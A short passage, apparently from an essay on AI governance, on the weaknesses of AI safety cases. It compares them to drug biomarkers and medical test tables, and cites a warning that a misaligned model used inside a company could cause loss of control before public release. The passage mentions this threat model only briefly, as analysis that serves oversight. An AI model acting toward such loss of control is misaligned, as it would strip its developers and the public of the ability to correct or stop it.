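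Safety cases have their own weaknesses. The developer usually writes the argument, and the reviewer needs enough expertise to notice what it leaves out. Each case also has to be argued from the beginning, like a biomarker that the FDA accepts for a single drug. Two-by-two tables show how often a medical test is right, but nobody yet knows how often accepted AI safety cases are. Barnett and Thiergart warn that training a powerful, misaligned model and using it inside the company could lead to a loss of control before release, so a safety case written for the public release may come too late.
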